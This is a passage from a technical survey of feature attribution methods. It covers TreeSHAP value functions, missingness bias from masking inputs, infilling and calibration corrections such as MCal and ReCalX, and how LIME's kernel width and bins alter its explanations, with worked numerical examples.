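| Exact marginal values, either tree | 0.5 | 0 |
| Exact conditional values, either tree | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Path-dependent, tree that splits only on $x_1$ | 0.5 | 0 |
| Path-dependent, tree that splits on $x_2$ first | 0.3 | 0.2 |

The path-dependent mode gives different explanations for two trees that make identical predictions for every possible input. In a forest, some trees will be more like the first and some more like the second, and the average explanation needn't match either the independent or the conditional Shapley values.

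Aas and colleagues warn that TreeSHAP can estimate conditional Shapley values very inaccurately when features depend on each other. In Frye and colleagues' drug data, TreeSHAP's scores roughly followed the marginal values but were larger for the most predictive feature, probably because trees tend to split on such features first.

Gnasso reports that recent releases of TreeSHAP use the marginal version by default, and Janzing and colleagues had noted a change toward it by 2019. Published TreeSHAP scores from different years may therefore come from different value functions, even if the software name and plots look the same. Sarpong and Commey think the value function is often the most consequential choice in Shapley-based attribution. A reader needs to know which one produced each score before comparing scores.

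## What do models do with unrealistic inputs, and can this be repaired?

An explanation method can replace a missing room count in a pricing model's input with a value from another row of the table. Images are harder to fill in, because a patch from another picture rarely fits the gap and an image classifier needs a colour for every pixel. Removing a dog's head from a photograph therefore means painting over it, usually in black or grey. Words are easier to delete, but many methods replace them with a placeholder symbol that keeps their position in the text. In both cases, the methods assume that the replacement is neutral, so that any change in the output comes from the loss of the feature.

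### A black patch is also evidence

Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, tested this assumption on 10,000 photographs from ImageNet, a standard image collection. They used ResNet-50, a convolutional network, which processes an image by sliding small filters across it. They blacked out squares of 16 by 16 pixels and recorded how the predictions changed. For a photograph of a flatworm, the network stopped predicting "flatworm" whether they covered the most important squares, the least important squares or a random selection. It predicted "crossword puzzle", "jigsaw puzzle" and "cliff dwelling" instead.

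"Crossword puzzle" is a fairly reasonable answer, because the altered photograph, like a crossword, is a grid with some squares blacked out. In the training images, sharp black squares probably appeared mostly on objects that really have them, so the squares would be evidence for those objects.

The same thing happened across the whole collection. When half of each image was blacked out at random, the predictions, which had been spread almost evenly across classes, became concentrated in a few, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. Predictions also changed quickly when the least important squares were blacked out first, so the lost content can't be the main cause. Once a quarter of the image was black, most of the new predictions had little to do with the original one.

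Other colours don't solve the problem. Jain and colleagues got similar results with the average colour of the dataset, a random colour for each image, and a random colour for each pixel. Blurring did less damage, but it also removes less information, since they could still roughly tell what a completely blurred image showed.

They then ran LIME with eight different baseline colours and compared the top-scoring squares for all 28 pairs of colours. For the ResNet, these squares overlapped almost as little as those from random explanations. Removing LIME's top-scoring squares also changed the network's predictions about as fast as removing random ones. A user who switched the baseline from black to white would therefore have got a largely different explanation of the same prediction, with no sign that either was better than chance.

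### Measuring missingness bias

Jain and colleagues named this shift missingness bias. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, define it as the divergence between class frequencies on blanked and clean inputs:

$$\text{MissingnessBias}(f) = D_{KL}\Big(E_{x'}\big[\text{Class}(f(x'))\big]\,\Big\|\,E_x\big[\text{Class}(f(x))\big]\Big)$$

Here $x$ is a clean input and $x'$ is an input with each feature blanked independently with a given probability. $\text{Class}(f(x))$ is a list with a 1 for the predicted class and a 0 for every other class, so its average gives the share of predictions in each class. If class $k$ has share $q_k$ on blanked inputs and $p_k$ on clean ones, the Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{KL}$ between the two sets of shares is $\sum_k q_k \ln(q_k/p_k)$, which is zero when the shares match.

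Suppose a classifier finds a tumour in half of all clean brain scans but in only 10% of blanked ones. The missingness bias is

$$0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{0.5} + 0.9\ln\frac{0.9}{0.5} = 0.37$$

The formula can understate or overstate bias. If blanking turned equally many scans from "tumour" to "healthy" and from "healthy" to "tumour", the share of scans with each label would stay the same and the measured bias would be zero. If the blanked region contained the tumour, "healthy" would be a sensible answer for what remains, but the formula would still count the change as bias.

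Sridhar and colleagues trained a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a set of small squares, to recognise tumours in brain scans. It correctly predicted "tumour" for a complete scan and when they kept only some of the relevant regions. But when they set irrelevant regions to black, leaving the tumour visible, the prediction changed to "healthy". The shift toward "healthy" persisted across the dataset even when they avoided masking the central squares, where tumours are most likely to be.

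Suppose, for example, that a model gives a scan a tumour probability of 0.95, and we divide the scan into 16 squares, one of which contains the tumour. Hiding the tumour lowers the probability by 0.30, and each black square lowers it by a further 0.04, whatever it covers. Occlusion then assigns 0.34 to the tumour square and 0.04 to each of the others. Shapley values with a black baseline are the same, because the effects add up. The tumour square still ranks first, but the 15 irrelevant squares together receive 0.60 of the total attribution of 0.94.

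If some of those 15 squares were already black, covering them would change nothing and their scores would be zero. The bright irrelevant squares would then seem to matter more than the black ones, only because the baseline is black. A black region that a radiologist considers important would also score zero.

More generally, a model can behave so differently on unrealistic and real inputs that an explanation hides what the model does. Sridhar and colleagues also point out this risk.

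### What a placeholder means to a language model

*The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) gives an example from text. Suppose we train a language model to rate single words as positive or negative, then explain each rating by replacing the word with a placeholder and comparing the model's two outputs. The placeholder never occurs in the rating data, so the model can't have learned a rating for it. Its output for the placeholder depends mainly on the random starting weights and the training settings.

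If the model is trained twice, both versions might give "good" a score of 0.9 and agree on every word except the placeholder, which the first scores at 0.5 and the second at 0.8. The attribution of "good" is then 0.4 in the first version and 0.1 in the second.

This may not be an error. Hase and colleagues accept that, for a particular trained model, the replacement did cause the drop in output. They object that people expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from its data, but a score that depends on the random starting weights reflects something else. The same dispute arose over permutation scores for forests that extrapolate.

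They also compared five ways of removing words. They trained ten BERT and ten RoBERTa models (two related language models) on each of two tasks. One task was to judge whether a film review is positive, and the other, called SNLI, was to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They then removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the words at random and measured the models' accuracy. All five methods removed the same words, so any difference in accuracy between methods comes from how the words were removed.

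Using the placeholder and making the network ignore the removed positions both worked comparatively well. Replacing a word's internal representation with zeros was up to 10.45 points worse than the placeholder for BERT on the film reviews. Deleting the words and closing the gap was up to 4.72 points worse than the best method for RoBERTa on the same task. The most elaborate method, averaging predictions over plausible replacement words, was regularly more than 10 points worse than the best one.

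That last result is surprising, because replacing the removed words with plausible ones should give the most realistic text. Hase and colleagues use accuracy to estimate how familiar the altered input is to the model. But when 80% of a review is removed, most of the text is filler, and a fluent review with the wrong sentiment would also lower accuracy. We therefore can't tell from this experiment whether accuracy fell because the text was unfamiliar or because it was misleading.

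### Filling the gap with something plausible

For images, *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation* (2018) replaces the removed pixels with the output of a generative model, which predicts them from the surrounding pixels. Its method, FIDO (Fill-In Drop-Out), assigns each pixel a probability of being dropped. It samples a set of pixels to drop, fills them in, gives the result to the classifier and adjusts the probabilities. The final probabilities form the explanation.

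In a photograph of a tench, a freshwater fish, FIDO highlighted part of the net around the fish, which an earlier method had missed. The paper suggests that the classifier uses this context. But the generative model that fills in removed regions uses it too. If the fish is removed and the net is left in place, a good generative model may fill the gap with another fish, and the classifier will again output "tench". The net would then look sufficient for the prediction even if the classifier does not use nets.

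The fish can lose most of its score in the same way. Suppose the classifier gives "tench" a probability of 0.95 with the fish and 0.05 without it. If covering the fish with a grey patch were truly neutral, the fish would score 0.90. If the filler instead restores a fish nine times out of ten, the average prediction is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.86, and the fish scores only 0.95 − 0.86 = 0.09.

Agarwal and Nguyen (2019), in *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*, modified three existing attribution methods so that a generative model fills in the removed features. On ImageNet and the scene dataset Places365, the modified methods produced more plausible altered images, and their explanations varied less with the methods' settings. The explanations also did better on three measures of accuracy. One was a deletion test, which removes the highest-scoring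 features and records how the classifier's output changes. This test also has to replace the features it removes, so its result may depend on whether it uses the same replacement as the explanation method.

Fillers can also make an image too regular. *Counterfactual Generation with Knockoffs* (2021) raises this objection to generative models and proposes filling the gaps with knockoffs, the artificial copies mentioned earlier as a repair for permutation importance.

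For text, *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization* (2020) averages over many replacement words. BERT estimates how probable each word $w$ is in the gap, and the method uses these probabilities to weight the classifier's predictions:

$$\sum_w p(w \mid x_{-i})\, f(x_{-i}, w)$$

The attribution compares this average with the original prediction, both converted to log-odds, the logarithm of $p/(1-p)$.

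Pham, Bui and colleagues (2021) found a flaw in this average in *Double Trouble*. In one of their examples, a review calls a film "a good stepping stone" for its director. Given the rest of the sentence, BERT assigns "stepping" a probability of 0.979, so the replacement is almost always the original word. If the classifier's output were 0.9 with "stepping" and 0.1 with any other word, the average would be 0.979 × 0.9 + 0.021 × 0.1 = 0.883. A word that changes the output by 0.8 would then appear to change it by less than 0.02. Pham and colleagues randomised the weights of the classifier's final layer three times, and the scores of such predictable words stayed near zero each time.

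These scores would mislead a reader who wants to know which words the classifier relies on. As with conditional permutation importance, though, they arguably give a correct measure of how little the word adds to the rest of the sentence.

Pham and colleagues tested the method on three datasets with six measures and found no evidence that it was better than deleting each word. The original claim of an improvement rested on a deletion test that also used BERT to replace words. The table shows their results on film reviews. A lower score means a better explanation.

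| How the test removes words | Averaging over BERT's words | Deleting the word |
|---|---|---|
| Replaces them with BERT's suggestion | 0.492 | 0.507 |
| Deletes them | 0.473 | 0.424 |

Each method scores best on the test that removes words the same way it does. Realistic replacements may still be worthwhile when many features are removed at once. LIME deletes half of the words in a text on average, which often ruins the grammar. When Pham and colleagues used BERT to fill these gaps, LIME's explanations improved in tests that retrain the classifier, but they agreed no better with the words that human annotators had marked.

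A filler is even more likely to restore the removed evidence if it is trained using the classifier's answer. In *Towards A Unified Information Bottleneck Framework for Time Series Explanations*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe *TimeX++*, a method for data such as heart recordings. They train a generator to turn a masked series into a realistic one that also receives the same label as the original. This keeps the classifier's inputs similar to its training data, but part of the evidence for the label may then come from the generator instead of the region that the explanation highlights.

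### Making missing parts familiar to the model

Developers can train the model on inputs with missing parts instead of making the altered inputs more realistic. Hase and colleagues added a second copy of every training example, with the same label but only 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of its words. For BERT on SNLI, this raised accuracy on masked text by up to 22.9 points and almost eliminated the differences between the replacement methods. On complete texts, accuracy fell by an average of 0.7 points across six datasets.

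The training also changed how convincing the explanations looked. A common test, sufficiency, keeps only the words in the explanation and measures how far the model's confidence falls. Hase and colleagues searched at random for the best selection of words. On SNLI, removing most of the words raised ordinary models' confidence by 1.5 points on average, but lowered the confidence of models trained on masked text by 15.4 points. The ordinary models therefore seem to have been confident partly because the remaining fragments were unfamiliar.

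For images, Jain and colleagues retrained the ResNet with half of the squares blacked out. Its predictions became much more stable under masking, and LIME's explanations of it became clearly better than random ones. As with LOCO, the objection is that the explanation describes the retrained model rather than the original. This matters less if developers train on masked inputs before deployment, as Hase and colleagues recommend, because users then receive explanations of the model they use.

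Masked training also changes what an explanation measures. The earlier model $f = x_1$ ignores a second feature, $x_2$, which has a correlation of 0.9 with $x_1$. If its developers hide $x_1$ in half of the training rows but keep the labels, the model will learn to predict about $0.9x_2$ for those rows. An explanation method that removes $x_1$ will then attribute part of the prediction to $x_2$, although the model uses $x_2$ only when $x_1$ is missing. The repair therefore moves the attributions toward conditional Shapley values.

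Jain and colleagues' main proposal is to leave the removed parts of an image out of a vision transformer's computation, which requires neither replacing them nor retraining the model. A vision transformer cuts an image into 16-by-16-pixel squares and turns each into a token, a list of numbers that also records the square's position. The later layers can process any number of tokens, so the method leaves out the tokens of the removed squares. The remaining tokens keep their original positions.

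With this change, predictions stayed spread across the classes, and the transformer often kept its original answer even when large parts of the image were missing. When its answer did change, the new one was usually related to the old. The baseline colour no longer affects LIME, because no colour is needed. In a separate test, Jain and colleagues removed the people from 21,634 photographs and checked which other objects the models still recognised. The transformer's answers for those objects changed less than the ResNet's.

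An image with half of its tokens missing is still unlike a complete training image. The best evidence that this does little harm is that a transformer retrained on such images behaved much like the original. Part of the advantage also comes from the architecture, since transformers were less affected than the ResNet even when Jain and colleagues blacked out the squares, although leaving out tokens worked better still. But black squares misled the transformer in the brain-scan case, so choosing a transformer without changing how features are removed is not a reliable solution.

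Built-in support for missing values does not always help either. XGBoost, a popular method that combines many decision trees, accepts inputs with empty cells. Sridhar and colleagues found that leaving cells empty instead of filling them with the average made missingness bias worse on two of their three tabular datasets.

### Correcting the scores after the model has run

Retraining is impossible for someone who can use a model only through its provider. Sridhar and colleagues propose MCal, which leaves the model unchanged and corrects its output scores. If $z$ is the list of raw scores for the $m$ classes, before the model converts them to probabilities, the corrected scores are

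$$R(z) = Wz + b$$

where $W$ is an $m \times m$ table of numbers and $b$ is a list of $m$ numbers. A problem with four classes needs only 20 numbers in total. MCal chooses them so that the corrected prediction for a blanked input matches the model's own prediction for the clean input as closely as possible. The fitting problem has no false optima that could trap the search, and each run in one of their experiments took at most five seconds.

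To see why such a simple correction can work, suppose a clean scan with a tumour has log-odds of 2, a tumour probability of 88%, and a clean scan without one has log-odds of −2, or 12%. Blanking lowers both by 3, to −1 and −5. The model now classifies both scans as healthy, with tumour probabilities of 27% and 1%. Adding 3 to the log-odds restores both predictions. But if blanking had pushed both scans to −5, no correction of the scores, including MCal's, could separate them, because the information that distinguished them would already have been lost inside the model.

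Sridhar and colleagues tested MCal on eight medical datasets: three sets of images (brain scans, chest X-rays and breast tissue), two sets of exam questions and three tables. The models were a vision transformer, the language model Llama-3.1-8B and XGBoost. MCal reduced missingness bias from 0.170 to 0.009 on one image dataset and from 0.102 to 0.00002 on one table. Retraining was the best method for the brain scans, leaving a bias of 0.0007, but it left biases of 0.170 and 0.152 on the two sets of exam questions.

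According to Sridhar and colleagues, MCal often beat retraining and didn't reduce accuracy on clean inputs, but those results used a separate correction for each share of blanked features. With a single correction for all shares, MCal usually did worse than retraining. It also needs the model's raw scores, which some providers don't release. It can overfit when there are many classes, since the full version of $W$ has a million entries for 1,000 classes.

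The evidence that MCal improves explanations is weaker than the evidence that it reduces the bias. On the brain scans, LIME and SHAP did better on the sufficiency test after the correction. But this test also blanks features, and MCal is designed to restore the original prediction on blanked inputs. The scores would probably have improved even if the feature ranking had stayed the same. In a small case study with GPT-4o-mini, the correction raised the score of "hematuria" (blood in the urine), which was relevant to the exam question, but no medical experts checked the results.

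Decker, Tresp and Buettner (2025), in *Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration*, correct a different property of the scores. A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that 70% of its predictions with 70% confidence are correct. They show that poor calibration on altered inputs distorts the measured value of a feature set $S$. With the usual loss for classifiers, the improvement from seeing the features in $S$, compared with blanking everything, is

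$$v(S) = D_{KL}\big(P_Y \,\|\, f_\varnothing\big) + I(f_S, Y) - CE(f_S)$$

The first term is the bias of the prediction when all features are blanked. The second is the information the prediction from $S$ contains about the true class $Y$, and the third is that prediction's calibration error. A set of informative features can therefore seem unhelpful because the model is overconfident when given only those features.

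The ReCalX method divides the model's raw scores by a number called the temperature before the model converts them to probabilities. A temperature above 1 makes the model less confident. ReCalX fits a separate temperature for each level of blanking, whereas ordinary temperature scaling uses one temperature fitted on clean inputs. The table shows the largest calibration error at any level of blanking for four image classifiers on ImageNet, with removed pixels set to zero.

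| Classifier | No correction | One temperature | ReCalX |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 0.418 | 0.181 | 0.013 |
| DenseNet121 | 0.377 | 0.264 | 0.010 |
| ViT (a vision transformer) | 0.262 | 0.306 | 0.008 |
| SigLIP | 0.201 | 0.148 | 0.030 |

Calibrating on clean images alone made the transformer worse on altered ones. ReCalX reduced the error for all four and made explanations less sensitive to small changes in the image. On a table of electricity prices, Decker and colleagues deleted the three features with the highest Shapley values and retrained the model. Its loss rose by 33% when they had corrected the model with ReCalX before ranking the features, and by 24% when they had not.

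The theoretical guarantee for single predictions is much less useful. With probability at least $1 - \delta$, the average squared difference between the actual explanation and the ideal one is at most twice the largest calibration error plus $\sqrt{8\ln(1/\delta)}$. For 95% confidence, the second term alone is 4.9, but the squared difference can never exceed 4 because Shapley values of a probability lie between −1 and 1. At that confidence level, the guarantee therefore excludes no possible difference, however well calibrated the model is.

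ReCalX also does not change missingness bias as the formula defines it, because dividing all the scores by the same number never changes which class has the highest score. In the tumour example, a temperature of 2 moves the log-odds of the blanked scan from −1 to −0.5 and its tumour probability from 27% to 38%, but the prediction is still "healthy". Decker and colleagues consider this an advantage, because they want an explanation to describe the original model and not a model with different predictions. MCal can change the predicted class, so it can correct the shift toward "healthy", but the explanation then describes the model together with its correction.

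### Using only real rows

Some methods avoid the problem by never altering an input. Cohort Shapley, developed by Mase and colleagues, defines $v(S)$ as the average prediction for the real rows that are similar to the input on the features in $S$. In the five-flat table, no other flat has flat E's floor area or room count. If "similar" means "equal", knowing either feature therefore raises the average from 298 to 540, so each feature gets 121, the same as its conditional Shapley value.

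But with a broader definition, such as within 40 m² and within two rooms, flat D also counts as similar to flat E on both features. The average is then 460 for either feature alone or for both together, and each feature gets 81. The two scores now add up to 162, although flat E's prediction is 242 above the average. The definition of similarity is therefore another setting the user has to choose, much like the bandwidth in the empirical method for conditional Shapley values.

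Li and Ting (2025), in *Distribution-Based Feature Attribution for Explaining the Predictions of Any Classifier*, make the use of unaltered data part of their definition of a valid attribution. Marginal SHAP and ordinary LIME fail this requirement. DLIME, which fits a linear model to a cluster of real rows around the input, meets it but uses only a small part of the data. Their own method, DFAX, uses all the rows. It asks how common the input's value of a feature is in the predicted class and in all other classes:

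$$I(x, j) = p_j(x_j \mid \text{predicted class}) - p_j(x_j \mid \text{other classes})$$

Here $p_j$ is the density of feature $j$, which DFAX estimates from the rows that the model assigns to each group. DFAX needs only the model's predictions for the existing rows.

DFAX scores each feature separately, which has two drawbacks. First, it misses interactions. In the XOR model with two fair coins, each coin shows 1 in half of the rows of each class, so both features get a score of zero. Second, like conditional Shapley values, DFAX gives credit to unused features that correlate with used ones. Suppose a model predicts class 1 whenever $x_1$ is positive and does not use $x_2$. Both features follow a standard normal distribution, and their correlation is 0.9. At the input (1, 1), DFAX with exact densities gives $x_1$ a score of 0.48 and $x_2$ a score of 0.47.

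Li and Ting compared DFAX with five other methods on ten datasets, using a deletion test and an insertion test, which adds the features back in order of importance. DFAX came first or second on nine datasets. Its average deletion score was 0.32, where lower is better, compared with 0.46 for DLIME and 0.52 for SHAP. On the insertion test, where higher is better, DFAX scored 0.77 and SHAP scored 0.55, below the 0.58 for random rankings.

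Both tests replace features with random noise, however, so they judge explanations by how the model behaves on the kind of input that the definition excludes. Li and Ting reply that the requirement applies to how a method builds an explanation, not to how researchers test it. But a method that describes real data could score poorly on such a test because of the noise, and SHAP may have done poorly partly because it replaces features with different values than the test does.

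Methods that use only real rows and the model's predictions for them must also give the same explanation for any two models that agree on every real row, and better estimates can't change this. They would give the same explanation for the two decision trees that priced the five flats. Only a query for a flat outside the table can show how the trees differ.

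## How do LIME's kernel width and bins change the explanation?

For each explanation, LIME runs the model on thousands of generated inputs that are not in the dataset, and its settings determine how much weight each prediction gets. For tabular data, the two main settings are the kernel width and the bins. Changing either can alter the size or even the sign of a coefficient while the model and the input stay the same.

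### The default settings

By default, LIME uses 5,000 copies and four bins per feature, each holding a quarter of the training data. For each feature of each copy, it picks one of the bins at random and draws a value from a normal distribution cut off at the bin's edges. A feature counts as unchanged if it landed in the original's bin. According to Garreau and von Luxburg, a copy in which $k$ features changed bins gets the weight

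$$\pi = \exp\left(-\frac{k}{2\nu^2}\right)$$

where $\nu$ is the kernel width. The regression that follows includes a ridge penalty, which adds the sum of the squared coefficients to the error and so pulls them toward zero.

Sources give different default values for $\nu$. In Hugging Face's *lime tabular*, a copy of LIME's source file, the default is $0.75\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of features (columns). *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (Shrestha, Dubey and Liu, 2025) uses the same value. *Explaining the Explainer* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) gives $0.75d$, but the same authors' later analysis of the default version gives $\sqrt{0.75d}$. *S-LIME* (Gaudel, Galárraga and colleagues, 2022) gives 0.75 for any number of features. DIANNA's *Source code for lime_tabular*, a wrapper around LIME, sets the default to 25. The table applies the weight formula above to each of these values.

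| Stated default | Width for 10 features | Weight of a copy with all 10 changed |
|---|---|---|
| $0.75\sqrt{d}$ (LIME's code) | 2.37 | 0.41 |
| $\sqrt{0.75d}$ | 2.74 | 0.51 |
| $0.75d$ | 7.5 | 0.91 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.0001 |
| 25 (DIANNA) | 25 | 0.99 |

With the kernel width set in the code, the minimum weight doesn't depend on the number of features. The width squared is $0.5625d$, so a copy that changes all $d$ features has a weight of $\exp(-d/(1.125d)) = 0.41$, compared with 1 for an unchanged copy. With ten features, the weighting raises the share of copies in the original's bin for any one feature only from 25% to about 27%. Shrestha and colleagues conclude that the default can't be regarded as truly local.

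The kernel formula also varies. The formula in the 2016 LIME paper has no 2 in the denominator, and *OptiLIME* (Visani, Bagli and Chesani, 2020) divides by the width without squaring it. For a copy at a distance of 2 and a width of 4, the three formulas give weights of 0.88, 0.78 and 0.37. A width taken from one paper can therefore produce quite different weights in another paper's formula.

### One model, several slopes

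The effect of the width is easiest to see without bins, which users can turn off. LIME then fits its line to the feature values themselves. Suppose the model is $f = x^3 - 3x$ and the input is $x = 0$, where the curve has a slope of −3. If the weighted copies follow a normal distribution around 0 with spread $s$, the fitted slope is

$$\frac{E[x f(x)]}{E[x^2]} = \frac{E[x^4] - 3E[x^2]}{E[x^2]} = \frac{3s^4 - 3s^2}{s^2} = 3s^2 - 3$$

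This is also the curve's average slope over the neighbourhood. The curve slopes downward between −1 and 1 and rises steeply outside that range, so a wider neighbourhood includes more of the rising parts.

| Spread $s$ | Fitted slope | Share of the variation that the line explains ($R^2$) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −2.97 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | −2.25 | 0.93 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 9 | 0.46 |

A user could conclude that $x$ lowers the prediction, has no effect or raises it, depending on the kernel width. If the feature's standard deviation in the training data is 3, the default width of 0.75 standard deviations gives the weighted samples a spread of 1.8 and the fitted line a slope of 6.72, although the curve falls at the input.

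The neighbourhood may also have the wrong centre. Without bins, LIME by default draws its copies around the mean of the training data, and the weights only partly pull them toward the input. For an input at $\xi$, a training mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the weighted copies are centred on

$$\frac{\xi}{1 + \nu^2}$$

With ten features and the default width, LIME's neighbourhood for an input two standard deviations above the mean is centred 0.30 standard deviations above the mean. If the model is again $x^3 - 3x$ and ignores the other nine features, its slope at $x = 2$ is 9, but LIME's line has a slope of −0.18. The software can also draw the copies around the input, which removes this shift but doesn't settle which width to use.

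### How a width can hide a feature

In 2020, Garreau and von Luxburg tested whether LIME works for a linear model, $f = 10x_1 - 10x_2$, with eight further features that the model ignores. At a kernel width of 1, LIME gave coefficients of about 11.4 for $x_1$ and −4.1 for $x_2$, although the two features have equally large effects. The coefficients of the other eight were zero apart from sampling noise. At a width of 0.53, the coefficient of $x_2$ also vanished, but that of $x_1$ did not.

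One version of LIME uses bins but weights each copy by its actual distance to the input. Each coefficient is then the slope multiplied by the difference between the feature's weighted mean among copies inside the input's bin and its weighted mean among copies outside.

Suppose a feature is standard normal and the input is 0.5, in the bin from 0 to 0.67. With a wide kernel, many copies outside the bin have negative values, so the feature's mean is higher inside the bin than outside. With a narrow kernel, most of the weight outside the bin lies just above 0.67, because the input is closer to that edge, so the mean is higher outside. For a model with a constant slope of 10, Garreau and von Luxburg's formula gives coefficients of 1.27 at a width of 1, zero at 0.69 and −1.87 at 0.4. The narrower kernel makes the explanation worse here because it reverses the sign of the feature's effect.

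The coefficient vanishes when the weighted copies are centred on the middle of the input's bin. For a bin from $q_-$ to $q_+$ and training data with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, this happens at

$$\nu^2 = \sigma^2\,\frac{2\xi - q_- - q_+}{q_- + q_+ - 2\mu}$$

provided that the right-hand side is positive. This critical width depends on the input, so a setting that works for one row can hide an important feature in the next.

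### For additive models, only the bins matter

Default LIME measures distance by counting changed bins, which removes the problem with the kernel width for linear models. Garreau and von Luxburg showed this in their later paper, assuming many perturbed copies and no ridge penalty. The penalty has almost no influence at normal widths.

A copy loses the same share of its weight for leaving the input's bin, whether it lands in the next bin or the farthest one. The weights therefore can't change the average over the other bins. Write $w = \exp(-1/2\nu^2)$ for the factor by which each changed feature reduces the weight, $p$ for the number of bins, $m_*$ for the mean of the feature's contribution in the input's bin, and $m_b$ for its mean in another bin $b$. Their Proposition 3 then becomes

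$$\beta = \frac{1+(p-1)w}{(p-1)w}\left[m_* - \frac{m_* + w\sum_{b \neq *} m_b}{1+(p-1)w}\right]$$

Putting the bracket over one denominator gives

$$\beta = \frac{(p-1)w\,m_* - w\sum_{b \neq *} m_b}{(p-1)w} = m_* - \frac{1}{p-1}\sum_{b \neq *} m_b$$

The kernel width cancels out of the coefficient. For a linear model, the coefficient is the slope times the difference between the feature's mean in the input's bin and the average of its means in the other bins. The width also cancels out for any other additive model, including $x^3 - 3x$, whose fitted slope depended heavily on the width without bins.

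The coefficient does depend on the number of bins. The table shows the coefficient for a feature spread evenly between −10 and 10, with a slope of 1 and an input of 1.

| Bins | Input's bin | Mean of that bin | Average of the other means | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 to 10 | 5 | −5 | 10 |
| 3 | −3.33 to 3.33 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 to 5 | 2.5 | −0.83 | 3.33 |
| 5 | −2 to 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
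| 10 | 0 to 2 | 1 | −0.11 | 1.11 |
| 11 | 0.91 to 2.73 | 1.82 | −0.18 | 2 |

As the number of bins grows, the coefficient approaches 1, which is the slope times the input's distance from the mean and also the feature's marginal Shapley value. But changing from four bins to five reduces the coefficient to zero, whatever the kernel width.

Garreau and von Luxburg confirmed this in an experiment with ten such features, 5,000 copies and 100 repetitions. They explained the same linear model at the same input with four bins and with five. The coefficients were clearly different from zero with four bins, but all close to zero with five.

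Four bins are safe in this example only because the data are symmetric. Suppose a credit score rises linearly with income, and the mean incomes in the four bins are 15,000, 25,000, 40,000 and 80,000. For an applicant in the third bin, the other three means also average 40,000, so the income coefficient is zero at LIME's default settings, although income affects every applicant's score. For an applicant in the second bin, the other three means average 45,000, so the coefficient is −20,000 times the slope of the score with respect to income.

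The coefficient also stays the same anywhere inside a bin and can jump at the bin's edge. With four bins on the range from −10 to 10, inputs of 0.01 and 4.99 both get a coefficient of 3.33, while an input of −0.01 gets −3.33. Each coefficient compares the input's bin with the others, which is how LIME labels its output, so the change of sign does not mean that the model's slope has changed.

Bins can mislead more seriously if the model's prediction changes within one. Suppose the model predicts 1 when $x$ is above 1 and 0 otherwise, with the same four bins. For an input of 0.5, the average prediction is 0.88 for LIME's copies in the bin from 0 to 5 and 0.33 for those in the other bins. The coefficient is the difference, 0.55, so in LIME's explanation a value between 0 and 5 raises the prediction. But the prediction for this input is 0, the lowest possible. Decision trees consist entirely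 of such steps, and Garreau and von Luxburg warn that they can produce misleading artefacts.

Their results show that, with enough copies, LIME gives a coefficient of zero to a feature the model doesn't use. This holds even if the feature correlates with one the model does use, because LIME draws the features independently. They also show that a small change to the model's predictions has a limited effect on the coefficients.

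### Interactions bring the width back

When features interact, both settings matter. Suppose a model predicts $2x_1$ if $x_2$ is in its highest quarter and $-x_1$ otherwise. Again, $x_1$ is spread evenly between −10 and 10, and the input has $x_1 = 1$ and an $x_2$ in the highest quarter. The coefficient of $x_1$ is then the earlier gap of 3.33 times the weighted average of the two slopes:

$$\beta_1 = 3.33 \times \frac{2 - 3w}{1 + 3w}$$

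The formula that applies to the input would on its own give a coefficient of 6.67.

| Kernel width | Coefficient of $x_1$ |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.78 |
| 1.06 (default for 2 columns) | 0.09 |
| 2.37 (default for 10 columns) | −0.66 |
| very large | −0.83 |

The default kernel width grows with the number of columns, including those the model ignores. Adding eight ignored columns to the two in this example changes the coefficient from slightly positive to clearly negative, although every prediction stays the same.

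When Garreau and von Luxburg varied LIME's width on a real dataset of wines, the coefficient of one of the four features they plotted changed sign. The model was a kernel regression, which is smooth and non-linear, and they used 1,000 copies and 100 repetitions for each setting. They call the sign change worrying because a user would draw opposite conclusions from two reasonable settings. They advise using a large width and consider the default satisfactory.

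That advice avoids erratic behaviour at small widths, but it gives up most of the locality. With a very large width, all copies count equally, and the coefficient becomes

$$\beta_j = \frac{p}{p-1}\Big(E[f \mid \text{feature } j \text{ in the input's bin}] - E[f]\Big)$$

where the averages are over LIME's independently drawn copies. This is essentially the height of a partial dependence plot in one bin, measured from its overall average. It also averages over the same unrealistic combinations of features. A coefficient that a user takes for a local explanation can therefore be close to a global average, as with the default width and ten columns.

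### What happens on real data

Users who want a more local explanation may try a much smaller width. Gaudel and colleagues tried this on a random forest trained on wine data, with binning turned off. At a width of 0.1, every coefficient was zero. The ranking of the features changed between widths of 0.75 and 100. For the two wines whose results they plotted in detail, LIME's linear model explained no more than 60% of the variation in the forest's predictions at any width.

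The zeros arise because almost no copies are close to the input. The wine data have 13 features, so even for an average wine, a typical copy is $\sqrt{13}$, or about 3.6, standard deviations away. At a width of 0.1, its weight is practically zero. The ridge penalty then far outweighs the total error, and the penalty is smallest when all coefficients are zero.

The penalty shrinks the coefficients much more when there are more features. With 5,000 copies, a kernel width of 0.1 and an input at the mean, it leaves about 83% of a linear model's coefficient with one feature, 33% with two and 5% with three. Visani and colleagues argue that LIME should drop the penalty, since the model's outputs contain no random noise that would justify it. Dropping it would prevent the shrinkage, but with so few effective copies the coefficients would depend heavily on the random draw.

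Amoukou and Brunel tested a less extreme change on the German credit dataset, which has 1,000 applicants and 20 features. They trained a random forest on 80% of the applicants and explained its predictions for the rest, first with the kernel width set to the median distance between pairs of applicants, a common rule of thumb, and then with half that width. Halving the width changed the sign of a fifth of the coefficients.

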